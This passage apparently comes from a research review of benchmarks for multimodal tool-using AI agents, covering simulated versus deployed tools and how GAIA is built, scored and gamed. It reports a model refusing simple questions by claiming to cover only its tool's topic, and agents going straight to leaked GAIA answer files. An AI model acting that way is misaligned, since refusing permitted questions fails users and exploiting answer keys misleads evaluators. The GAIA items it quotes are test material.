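Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks with documents, charts or tables, 48% of those with text-rich photos and 34% of those with photos containing little text. It completed only 37% of the tasks with screenshots of software, although these are perfectly sharp. Small, dense text can evidently be as hard as a cluttered photo, but the tasks also differed between the groups. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnosis relies on a judge model's verdicts and not on a controlled experiment. Giving agents the same information once as images and once as text would show more directly how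 much the images lower their completion rates.

### Tools that always work

For the soda question, a benchmark's builders could write a simulated search tool that returns one paragraph listing the shops that stock the drink, and the agent could copy its answer from that paragraph. A deployed search engine might time out, or it might return the maker's home page, a recipe, an advertisement and a shop that has closed. The agent would then have to decide which results to trust and whether to search again.

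Simulation can also make a task harder. A scripted tool can handle only the calls its builders expected, so an agent that takes a sensible but unexpected approach may get an error where the deployed tool would have worked.

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simulated tool can compensate for poor perception. Its 1,590 tasks are built around real first-person videos of places such as shops and kitchens, some of which the researchers filmed with smart glasses, but the tools, database and user are simulated. The researchers filled the database with the products visible in the videos, and a search for part of a product's name returns every match, so an agent that can read only half of a label may still find the product. A real shop's system might not list the product, or might list it under another name. The tasks are still hard, partly because many have conditions, such as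 putting a sweet wine in the basket only if the bottle in the video costs over $100. The best model completed only 35% of the tasks.

#### What goes wrong with deployed tools

*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often deployed tools cause failures. Its scaffold gives a model nine working tools, including text recognition, object detection and web search. The model Kimi K3 diagnosed 9,893 failed runs by the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, and its diagnoses matched human ones in 92 of 100 sampled cases. In tasks about finding and counting objects, wrong tool output was the main cause of 75% of the failures. The detector often missed or merged objects in pictures that contained more than 25. A simulated detector that always returned the correct boxes would have removed that cause. In search tasks, the most common cause (49%) was a tool call that the model never made, which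 perfect tools would not have fixed.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much tidy tool output matters. They first gave models raw access to the tools, then added a layer that makes each result easier to read, for example by replacing a long string of numbers with a labelled picture. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 37.1 without tools, 40.8 with raw tools and 44.2 with the added layer. On general questions about images, raw tools lowered its score from 58.0 to 52.4, and the layer raised it to 56.1. A benchmark with neatly formatted tool output may therefore overstate what a small model can do with raw output. But the layer also gave the model fuller descriptions of the tools, so the gain isn't due to tidiness alone.

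A deployed tool can also damage information that the agent already had. Huang and colleagues gave models five tools for repairing photographed documents, for example by removing shadows or sharpening blurred text. Running all five on every photo in random order lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score from 83.0 to 79.0, because the repairs sometimes distorted the text. When the model used a tool only if it could not answer from the photo, and discarded any repair that made the relevant text harder to read, its score rose to 84.3. If a benchmark's simulated tool always returned a better page, checking the results would not improve an agent's score.

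These studies show that faulty and untidy output causes failures. None of them ran the same tasks with both simulated and deployed tools, so they don't measure how many points simulation adds to a score.

### Tests with real images and working tools

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines images, documents, audio and video with 324 working tools. Its 100 tasks cover customer service and creative work, such as making a welcome presentation for a hotel from a template. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, and many tasks require it to look at what it has made and correct it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32.0% of the tasks, the best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41.0%, and people completed 94.0%. With only 100 tasks, Opus 4.6's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 41%, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the gap between models and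 people is too large to be explained by the small number of tasks. No GPT-6 model was tested.

Agents often chose the wrong tool or gave it invalid arguments. Stronger models made fewer of these errors but more often misread an image or stopped without checking their work. In one failed run, the agent made a presentation without looking at the slides, which had overlapping elements.

TOBench is less realistic than its working tools suggest. A language model wrote the scenarios and requests, under instructions not to mention tool names. Two doctoral students spent about a month collecting input files from real workflows, but some of the files may be generated. The researchers also dropped tasks whose tools were too unreliable, which helped reduce about 200 cases to 100 tasks. They reworked the output of many of the remaining tools and made the error messages more helpful to agents. Each task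 gives the agent only the relevant groups of tools, plus some common utilities. These choices make the score more dependable for comparing models, but it is probably higher than the same agents would get with whatever tools a company has.

Zhou and colleagues ran models on 22 existing image benchmarks, with and without tools, and found that better models and a better scaffold both raised scores considerably. GPT-6 Astra averaged 60.3 without tools and 70.2 with OpenVLHarness. It gained most on questions that require looking something up. Its score rose from 28.0 to 53.7 on one set of visual search questions, but only from 82.0 to 86.4 on a set of counting questions.

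The smaller GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 45.8 to 56.5 with OpenVLHarness but fell to 43.8 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At the highest reasoning setting, Luna did about as well with Codex (48.6) as without tools (48.0).

The four tests combine real and simulated parts differently:

| Test | Images or video | Tools | Requests | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOBench | Collected files, some possibly generated | Deployed, with tidied output | Model-written | 41.0% |
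| MM-ToolSandBox | Real images from existing datasets | Simulated apps | Model-written, from a simulated user | 48.8% |
| EgoBench | Real first-person video | Simulated | Prepared tasks, from a simulated user | 35.0% |
| OpenVLHarness | Images from existing datasets | Deployed, with tidied output | Questions from existing datasets | 70.2 (average) |

The scores don't rise or fall with the number of real parts. The two tests with simulated tools are about as hard as TOBench, and OpenVLHarness has the highest score although its tools are deployed. The tasks differ too much for the table to show the effect of any one part, but it does show that simulated tools don't necessarily make a benchmark easy. MM-ToolSandBox's score is probably a little too low, because its judge model passed 34 of 100 sampled runs, while a majority of three human experts passed 44.

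### Answers lost because a tool is available

Benchmarks that include only tasks requiring tools can also overstate ability, because some models stop answering simple questions when they have a tool they don't need. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions in ten subject areas, first without tools and then with a tool from the same area that could not provide the answer. For example, a model with a currency converter might be asked for the euro's currency code. On average, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%, but results varied greatly between models.

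| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with an unneeded tool | How often it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Llama often called the useless tool. Flash-Lite rarely did, but it acted as if it could only answer questions the tool covered. It correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that checks only whether a model avoids irrelevant tools would give Flash-Lite a high score for this behavior.

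Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 95.4% of the questions correctly when they required the tool. If half of a user's questions required the tool and the other half were like the ones in the table, it would answer about 80% correctly. A benchmark made up only of tool questions would therefore overstate its success rate by 15 points.

The evidence comes from text questions and from models that are old or small by late-2026 standards, and two of the six models were almost unaffected. The problem also depends partly on setup. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%, although such instructions also made models use the tool somewhat less when they needed it.

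## How GAIA is built and scored

In November 2023, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues from Meta, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the agent project AutoGPT published *GAIA*, a set of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. People wrote all the questions. GAIA has no simulated tools; agents work on the open web with whatever tools their developers give them.

Mialon and colleagues observed that exams that are hard for people were no longer hard for models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and people without specialist training scored 34.5%. Benchmark builders were responding with even harder tasks, but these are harder to grade, because few people can check an advanced proof and a model is poor at grading a better one. Mialon and colleagues instead looked for tasks that people find simple but tedious, such as looking up a fact, combining it with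 another from a different page, doing a small calculation and reporting one short answer. Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them usually makes the answer wrong.

The GAIA paper compares this design to proof of work, a computer security technique that can deter junk mail. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, while the receiver can check the solution almost instantly. A GAIA question likewise takes many actions to answer and a moment to check. But a correct GAIA answer is weaker proof of work done than a solved puzzle, because the puzzles have no known shortcut, whereas an agent may remember an answer, find it online or guess it. One question asks for the two colours of a missing Rubik's cube piece. Only 12 pieces have two colours, so a blind guess would be right at least one time in 12.

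Mialon and colleagues also object to tests, such as APIBench and API-Bank, that put an assistant in a closed environment with a fixed set of APIs. A high score on such a test may show only that the assistant has learned those APIs. GAIA doesn't prescribe which tools to use or how to reach the answer.

Because each developer chooses the tools, scores from different scaffolds are hard to compare. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), for example, gave its agents five tools for searching the web, reading pages, running code, analysing images and processing audio. Five general tools are also easy to tell apart, so GAIA is a poor test of whether an agent can find the right tool among thousands of similar ones, as it must in ToolBench.

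### Writing and checking the questions

The researchers wrote some questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. Most questions rest on a "source of truth", either a web page unlikely to disappear, such as a Wikipedia article, or a file that comes with the question. The rest are self-contained puzzles. Each answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time and not appear on the internet in plain text. Writers also had to check that any website they relied on allowed bots, and to believe that an assistant able to answer such questions "would help you a lot".

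GAIA's questions don't come from records of real use, so their realism depends on what the writers imagined people would ask. Most writers started from their sources, combined facts until they had a specific answer, and then wrote a question to fit it. The questions tend to reveal the page they were written from, much as ToolBench's requests tend to reveal the tool they were written from.

Two new annotators then independently answered each of 623 draft questions. In the conference version of the paper, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024) report that both annotators matched the writer's answer on 55% of the drafts, only one did on 27%, and neither did on 18%. A question counted as good if both matched, or if one matched and the other had made a mistake. By this standard, 68% of the drafts were good as first written, with the share falling from 75% at the easiest of GAIA's three levels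 to 47% at the hardest.

The researchers repaired or removed the rest. They say that most disagreements needed only a simple fix, but they seem to have removed more questions than they repaired. If all 466 final questions came from the 623 drafts, they removed 157, and if they also kept every good draft, they repaired only about 42.

The GAIA paper estimates that each question took two hours of annotators' time, including checks and repairs, or about 930 hours for the whole set. At that rate, the 23,000 questions in ToolVQA would have taken 46,000 hours.

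According to the annotators' notes, 355 of the 466 questions required web browsing, 154 code or a calculator, 138 understanding images, audio or video, and 129 reading various file types. In an initial count, the questions had 109 attached files, including 29 spreadsheets and only 25 PNG or JPEG images. GAIA therefore mainly tests finding and combining information on the web, and tests reading users' photos only to a small extent.

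### The ice-cream question

GAIA leaves the agent a lot to work out. In one question, the user attaches a photo of a pint of ice cream and asks how many percent its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, "using the standards as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". The answer should be a plus or minus sign and a number with one decimal place, in this case +4.6.

The question doesn't name any tools or list any steps. A reasonable plan would be:

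| Step | Tool | Help from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Find the ice cream's fat content, by reading the tub or by identifying the product and looking it up | Text or image recognition, perhaps a search engine | The photo |
| Find the federal minimum for butterfat | Web browser | The website to use |
| Check the article as it stood in 2020 | Wikipedia's page history or a web archive | The year |
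| Divide the weight of the fat by the weight of the ice cream | Calculator | None |
| Subtract the minimum and round the result | Calculator | The format of the answer |

In the United States, ice cream must contain at least 10% milkfat, according to Food Label Maker's *Ice Cream Nutrition Label*, a guide for manufacturers. If Wikipedia gave the same figure in 2020, the answer of +4.6 means this ice cream contained 14.6% fat. For instance, a label listing 19 grams of fat in a 130-gram serving would give 19 / 130 = 14.6%, which is 4.6 percentage points above the minimum. If the agent misread 19 as 16, it would answer +2.3 even if it did every later step correctly.

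The agent also has to decide whether all the fat counts as butterfat. The question includes the assumption that the whole pint is ice cream, presumably so that the agent doesn't have to allow for nuts or pieces of biscuit.

Even with this detail, the question can be read two ways. A fat content of 14.6% is 4.6 percentage points above 10%, but it is also 46% higher than 10%. An agent that answered +46.0 would get no credit, even though it had found the right facts and used "percent above" in its ordinary sense. Mialon and colleagues accept that some questions may be ambiguous to a perfectly logical machine, as long as people agree on the meaning, because they want assistants to understand questions as people do.

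### Three levels of difficulty

GAIA sorts its questions by the number of steps and tools that the annotators used:

| Level | Typical question | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tools, or one tool and at most 5 steps | 146 |
| 2 | Roughly 5 to 10 steps, combining several tools | 245 |
| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 75 |

The limits on steps and tools are loose. One Level 1 question is about the number of people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients, "as listed on the NIH website" (the US National Institutes of Health), and its annotator recorded eight steps. Another is about how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. The documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, reproduces that question's record, which lists four steps but three tools: a web browser, a search engine and a calculator.

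A person's steps also don't correspond exactly to an agent's tool calls. The annotator for the clinical trial question searched Google for "nih", clicked the top link, searched that site, and clicked through several pages to the enrolment figure. An agent that searched for the trial directly might need only two or three calls. The levels still matched the difficulty for the systems tested in 2023, which all did worse at Level 2 than at Level 1 and got no Level 3 questions right.

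### Scoring by exact match

The researchers published the answers to 166 questions, along with the annotators' notes, and withheld the other 300 for a public leaderboard. Later users count 165 questions in the public set. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) lists 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3, so one Level 3 question is worth almost four percentage points of the Level 3 score. It also warns that an agent with web search could find the public answers online.

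A standard prompt tells the model to finish with its answer in a fixed format, normally without units, articles or abbreviations. A short program then tidies up the answer and compares it with the correct one. The scoring code published by Hugging Face treats three types of answer differently:

- **Numbers:** The program removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas, and then requires exactly the same value. For the ice cream, "4.6" and "+4.6%" would pass, but "4.5" and "about 4.6" would fail.
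- **Words:** The program ignores capital letters, spaces and punctuation. If the answer is Saint Petersburg, "saint petersburg" passes and "St. Petersburg" fails.
- **Lists:** The program splits the answer at every comma and semicolon, and requires the same items in the same order. A question about the colours of an object in the film *Goldfinger* therefore specifies alphabetical order, because "white, orange" would fail where "orange, white" passes.

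These rules can penalise an agent for following instructions. A Level 3 question in the 2023 paper asks for an astronaut's surname and the minutes he spent in space, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The correct answer is "White; 5876". An agent that wrote "White; 5,876", as instructed, would fail under the published code, because the comma splits the answer into three items instead of two. The conference version of the paper leaves out the instruction about commas.

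Exact matching rarely passes a wrong answer, but it can reject a right one in an unexpected form, so its errors mostly make scores too low. Some researchers correct for this. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, for example, uses a language model to decide whether an answer that fails the match means the same as the correct one. The same answers can therefore score higher in that paper than on the official leaderboard.

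Zhu and colleagues rated ten benchmarks with a checklist based on their two validity conditions. GAIA scored 100 out of 100 for outcome validity, which concerns grading, and 60 for task validity. τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified each scored 50 for outcome validity and 100 for task validity.

### The results in 2023

The best AI system in the original tests, GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for ChatGPT), answered 15% of the questions correctly. People answered 92% correctly, taking about 7 minutes per question at Level 1 and 18 minutes at Level 3. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* has since listed a score of 93%, from June 2026.

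In the table, the last column weights each level by its number of questions.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo without tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7% |
| AutoGPT (GPT-4 choosing its own tools) | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% |
| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
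| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

#### A person chose the plugins

GPT-4 could not choose its own plugins in 2023, so the researchers guessed which abilities mattered most for each question and switched on either a mode for running code and reading files or up to three outside plugins. They often picked one plugin for reading links, one for browsing the web and one for calculations.

This choice gave GPT-4 a hint. GAIA's questions leave the agent to work out which tools it needs, but here a person had already read the question and done part of that work. It was like telling the agent that the ice-cream question required a browser and a calculator. Mialon and colleagues therefore call the score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might achieve if it could select stable plugins automatically. No one could reproduce the score exactly, because plugins kept changing or disappearing from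 the store.

AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 choose its own tools, answered a third as many questions. Some of that gap may be due to the missing hint, but AutoGPT also did worse at Level 2 than GPT-4 without any tools, so its scaffold must have caused other problems. The 15% also isn't a true upper limit. The researchers used either the code mode or the plugins, so GPT-4 may have been unable to answer questions that required both running code on an uploaded spreadsheet and searching the web.

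#### How good people are at GAIA

The human score comes from the annotators who checked the draft questions, and it counts only their attempts at questions judged good. A question counted as good only if at least one of its two checkers matched the writer's answer, so the human score could not have been lower than 50%, however hard the questions were. Across all 623 drafts, the checkers matched the writer's answer in a little over two-thirds of their attempts. Many of the mismatches must have come from faulty questions, but some sound questions may have been dropped because both checkers got them wrong.

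The people who wrote and checked the questions were also better educated than average. All were based in the United States, and the lowest education level the paper lists for them is a bachelor's degree. The conclusion that people were far ahead of GPT-4 in 2023 still holds, but this makes 92% an unreliable threshold for saying that a later system has overtaken the average person.

#### Answers without much tool use

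To check that the answers weren't already available online, the researchers typed each question into a search engine and looked at the first page of results. This answered 7.4% of the Level 1 questions, or about 11, and none at the higher levels.

The rule against answers in plain text did not always hold. One question asks for the city where certain Vietnamese moth specimens ended up, as described in a 2010 paper. GPT-4 with web browsing needed only one search, because the paper's title gives the location as St. Petersburg.

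GPT-4 also answered some questions without any tools. Mialon and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model combining facts it had memorised. A correct answer therefore doesn't always show an ability to use tools.

### What the score leaves out

GAIA grades only the final answer. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but say that several routes can lead to the same answer and that there is no simple way to grade them. An agent can therefore get full credit for a lucky guess, or none for doing nine steps correctly and making a rounding error in the tenth. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model, the search engine or the image reader failed. Developers can optionally submit a record of the agent's reasoning to the leaderboard.

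In GAIA, agents do almost nothing on websites except click and read. GAIA leaves out tasks such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting, partly to avoid spamming real sites. A high score is therefore not evidence that an assistant can safely book a flight, where a mistake may cost money and be hard to undo.

All the questions are in English, and many depend on English-language pages. Mialon and colleagues say GAIA can't show whether an assistant is useful to people who don't speak English, who they say make up 80% of the world's population.

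Pages on the open web change or disappear, which can make a question impossible to answer. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that live search results make an agent's success on the same question vary between runs. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to use frozen copies of websites where possible. That would make scores easier to reproduce, but it would also make the test more like the closed environments that GAIA's creators wanted to avoid.

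### Precise questions and natural requests

To give each question only one correct answer, the writers often had to word it more precisely than a user would. The question about Kipchoge asks "how many thousand hours" he would take to run to the Moon at its closest approach. The instructions are to use the minimum perigee (the shortest distance from the Earth) on Wikipedia's page about the Moon, round to the nearest 1,000 hours and leave out commas.

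Someone curious about how long it would take Kipchoge to run to the Moon might be happy with "about two years". That would be a good answer, since the annotator's figures of 4 minutes 37 seconds per mile and 225,623 miles give about 17,360 hours, or 723 days. But an exact-match grader could not accept it without also accepting "roughly 17,000 hours", "a little under two years" and many other phrases. GAIA's precise version of the question is not entirely clear either. An agent could reasonably answer 17, because the question asks for thousands of hours, or 17000, because it asks for a result rounded to the nearest 1,000. The annotator's own notes mention rounding to the nearest 100.

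Precise wording can make a question easier because the agent doesn't have to choose a source, decide which of several figures to use or judge how exact the answer should be. The annotator who looked up the clinical trial began by searching for "nih", a word taken from the question. A user who didn't know where trials are registered could not have given that clue. The explicit requests in older benchmarks contain similar hints, but about which tool to call instead of where to look.

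The same precision can also make scores too low, because an agent may find the right information and lose the point over a comma or the meaning of "percent". The 2023 tests used only the precise versions, so they don't show which effect is larger.

The alternative is to ask natural questions and have a person or a model judge the answers. People are slow and expensive, and in 2023 no model was clearly stronger than the best ones being tested. Judges also make mistakes. The one in MM-ToolSandBox, for example, passed fewer runs than human experts did. Mialon and colleagues suggest that judging could be easier for GAIA because the judge could compare each answer with the correct one. But they chose simple, automatic grading and accepted that some questions would sound unnatural. They write that in practice a user would leave out details. A useful assistant, they add, would cite its sources or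 rely on the most trustworthy one, but GAIA gives no credit for doing either.

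## What the rise in GAIA scores shows

The best score on GAIA rose from 15% in November 2023 to 93% in June 2026, just above the 92% that people scored. But the 15% covers all of GAIA's questions, while the 93% covers only the 301 whose answers are withheld. Developers run their agents on these questions themselves and submit the agents' answers for grading. Many other scores come from the 165 public questions.

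Announced records can be hard to compare because some are for the withheld questions and others for the public ones. The investor Red Cell Partners reports in *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again* that the company Trase reached 66.78% on the withheld questions. OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, scored 67.36% on the public questions, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the agent Manus at 86.5%. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* puts Manus at about 73.4% on the public questions, based on its results at each level, so the higher figure may cover only one level.

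| Date | System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | Both sets | 15% |
| September 2024 | Trase | Withheld | 35.5% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research, one attempt | Public | 67.4% |
| 2025 | Trase | Withheld | 66.8% |
| April 2026 | Leni, a business analyst agent | Public | 75.2% |
| By April 2026 | Agents from Alibaba Cloud and Suzhou AI Lab | Withheld | 92.4% |
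| Mid-2026 | Best of 15 models in one Princeton scaffold | Public | 79.2% |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai | Withheld | 93.4% |

In *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), CustomGPT.ai reports that its agent answered 281 of the 301 withheld questions correctly. It scored 98% on Level 1, 92% on Level 2 and 90% on Level 3, compared with 94%, 92% and 87% for people. With 301 questions, its success rate on similar ones could plausibly be between 90% and 96%. The human figure is also uncertain, so the result doesn't show that the agent is better than people at this kind of task. The entries tied for second place are only three questions behind.

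Repeated entries may also push the top scores up a little. The JoinAI team's score rose from 86.7% to 90.7% over four listed versions, and the name of CustomGPT.ai's entry ends in "v22". Hugging Face says that GAIA's creators list only the best of their own runs. Later versions may well be better agents, but choosing the best of many results also favors lucky runs.

### Better models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the public GAIA questions, using the same scaffold. The models came out between March 2024 and May 2026. Their accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2% in *Benchmark*, Princeton University's online table of the results.

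This is strong evidence that better models account for most of the rise, since every model had the same tools. Some of the difference could still come from the scaffold if it suits recent models better than older ones.

### Better scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a Princeton project that runs agents under the same conditions and records what they cost. The project's results page for GAIA's public questions, *GAIA Benchmark* (Princeton University), covers 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The project used two scaffolds: its own HAL Generalist Agent, designed for many benchmarks, and Open Deep Research, designed for web research.

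Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of the questions correctly in the generalist scaffold with high reasoning, at a cost of $666. In Open Deep Research, at its standard reasoning setting, it answered 57.6% correctly and cost $1,686. The more expensive run scored lower, but the runs differed in both scaffold and reasoning setting. The next table compares the scaffolds with the same model at the same setting. One of its results, 68.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, comes from the front page of Princeton University's *HAL*.

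| Model and reasoning setting | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 68.5% ($562) | 25.5% ($1,474) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2% ($73) | 47.9% ($81) |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5% ($59) | 55.8% ($185) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% ($5) | 28.5% ($13) |

Switching scaffolds changed the score of Opus 4.1 by 43 points and that of o4-mini with high reasoning by about one point. The choice of scaffold can also reverse a ranking, since Opus 4.1 was the best of these models in one scaffold and the worst in the other.

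The generalist scaffold may not be that much better. Kapoor and colleagues found that a specialised scaffold beat it in 20 of 24 comparisons on two other benchmarks. The generalist scaffold usually won on GAIA, but Princeton's researchers later found in an audit that it had given agents ways to reach the answers. The runs in the table appear to predate the repairs, so leaked answers may explain part of its lead. Each entry is also a single run, so a software fault could lower the score by many points. In the same audit, the researchers found that the scaffold failed on every question with an Excel file because a software component was missing.

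More reasoning often failed to raise scores. Across all the benchmarks in HAL, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. On GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% at its standard setting and 70.9% with high reasoning.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* breaks down how a scaffold can help, although it is a company's study of its own product, Leni, and relies partly on internal estimates. With minimal tools, the underlying model answered about 60% of the public questions correctly. Splitting the work between a planner and several executors raised this to about 70%. Sending each step to the most suitable model raised it to about 74%, and checking results before continuing to 75.2%.

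CustomGPT.ai also credits its scaffold. Its team didn't train a model, and spent about $30,000 over five months, mostly on engineering. The agent checks every action, and if one way of fetching a web page fails, it tries others. The other leading entries also combine models from several companies. Alibaba Cloud's, for example, uses six model families, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini.

The best of these systems scored 14 points more than the best single model in Princeton's scaffold. This gap is only a rough measure of what extra engineering can add, because the systems answered the withheld questions while the single model answered the public ones.

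### Several attempts at each question

An agent can also improve its score by answering a question many times and submitting its most common answer. This works when correct attempts agree and mistakes differ. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.36% with one attempt and 72.57% with 64. A user could get the same benefit, but would have to pay for 64 attempts.

Leni's score rises from 75.2% to 83.0% if a question counts as solved when any attempt was right, but a user with several conflicting answers wouldn't know which one to choose. The company had earlier announced 77.6%, but its researchers later found that this figure mixed single attempts at some levels with the best of several attempts at others. They corrected it after regrading all 803 stored runs.

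### Leaked answers

In 2023, Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to be hard to game, partly because its questions drew on varied sources and its answers were not supposed to appear online in plain text. But the answers to the public questions were published online in plain text. Copies of the questions have also spread to other sites, although Hugging Face asks people not to repost them or train models on them.

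Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of agents' runs for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, another test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. They did not include GAIA in that search, but Princeton's researchers later audited their GAIA scaffold. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three problems:

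- The folder that an agent could open contained a file with the correct answer.
- The location of attached files included the name "gaia-benchmark", which told the agent which test it was taking.
- Agents could open online copies of the answer file, and in many cases they went straight to one.

The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked the best-known copies. They don't say how many points the leaks had added.

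The Leni study estimates how much leaked answers could have raised one agent's score. It searched all 803 runs for the addresses of pages known to contain GAIA questions or answers, and found them in 25 runs. In nearly all of these, the address appeared in search results and the agent did not open the page. Seven of the 25 runs counted towards the agent's 75.2% score, all with correct answers. Treating all seven as failures lowers the score to 70.9%. That probably excludes some answers the agent found without using a leaked copy, but the search would also have missed any copy at an unknown address.

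Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks in what the agents read and found that these raised scores on medical benchmarks by up to 4%. When an agent found a page with both the question and its answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. Old exam questions are copied all over the web, so the 4% figure may not apply to GAIA, but it is close to the largest effect the Leni study allows for.

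Models can also memorise answers during training, which leaves no suspicious search in the record. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. GAIA's public answers have been online since 2023, so models may have learned them too.

Questions can reach training data by accident. In the Leni study, researchers searched 30,104 user messages, a source of the product's training data, and found nearly exact copies of two public GAIA questions that employees had typed in while testing the product. The company says it excludes test accounts from training.

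Leaks of the published answers can't easily explain the highest scores, which come from questions whose answers are withheld. CustomGPT.ai says it also blocked its agent from GAIA's datasets. Developers could still work out the withheld answers by hand, because they have the questions and don't have to submit a record of how their agent found each answer, but these sources contain no evidence that the leading teams did this. Leaks probably added a few points to some scores on the public questions, but most of the rise since 2023 is real.

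### The same question five times

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish an agent that always answers the same 79% of questions correctly from one with a 79% chance on every question. The first is much easier to use, because its developers can find out which questions it fails and keep people in charge of those.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran each question five times. They measured consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs with a correct answer, and averaged the result over all questions. A question scores 1 if all five answers are right or all five are wrong, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

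The most accurate model, at 79.2%, averaged 0.84, so it gave both right and wrong answers to between 17% of the questions (if every split was three to two) and 25% (if every split was four to one). Given its accuracy, it answered between 59% and 74% of the questions correctly all five times. The researchers also reduced randomness in the models' output where they could, so results may vary more in ordinary use.

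Total scores hide much of this variation because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In four complete runs of Level 1, Leni answered 44, 43, 43 and 43 of the 53 questions correctly. Yet even between the two most similar runs, five questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

#### Knowing which answers to check

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished. They compared every right answer with every wrong one to see how often the right answer had the higher rating. Random ratings would put the right answer higher 50% of the time. The most accurate model did so only 57% of the time, while another model, with 68.5% accuracy, did so 80% of the time.

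Someone who has time to check only the doubtful answers might therefore do better with the less accurate model. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate was also smaller, at 3 percentage points compared with 21 for the most accurate model.

Newer models had not solved these problems by mid-2026. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

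#### Typos, new formats and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of GAIA's careful wording by having GPT-4o rewrite the questions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information. One rewritten question was "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls".

The most accurate model kept 88% of its original accuracy, which would take it from 79% to about 70%. The model with the best confidence ratings kept 77%, a fall from 68.5% to about 53%. Across the 15 models, the share kept ranged from 66% to 100%. Some of the loss may come from faulty rewriting, because an exact-match grader will reject an answer if GPT-4o dropped a rounding instruction. Even so, these results suggest that GAIA's careful wording raises many models' scores.

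Format changes reduced accuracy much less. The researchers wrote dates differently, changed capitalization and rearranged search results, and every model kept at least 91% of its accuracy.

They also made tools fail at random, and 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The test was mild, though, because the software retried failed calls. Faults affected 20% of tool calls, and each was retried up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries would fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls failed for good. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents can cope with a website that stays down for hours.

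### Questions that go out of date

Even web pages that GAIA's writers expected to last can disappear. Papers With Code, one of their examples, shut down in 2025. The writers also put dates in many questions. One asks about NASA astronauts "as of August 2023", so the correct answer stays the same even if an astronaut flies again. But an agent still has to find a page that shows the situation in 2023, which gets harder as sites are updated.

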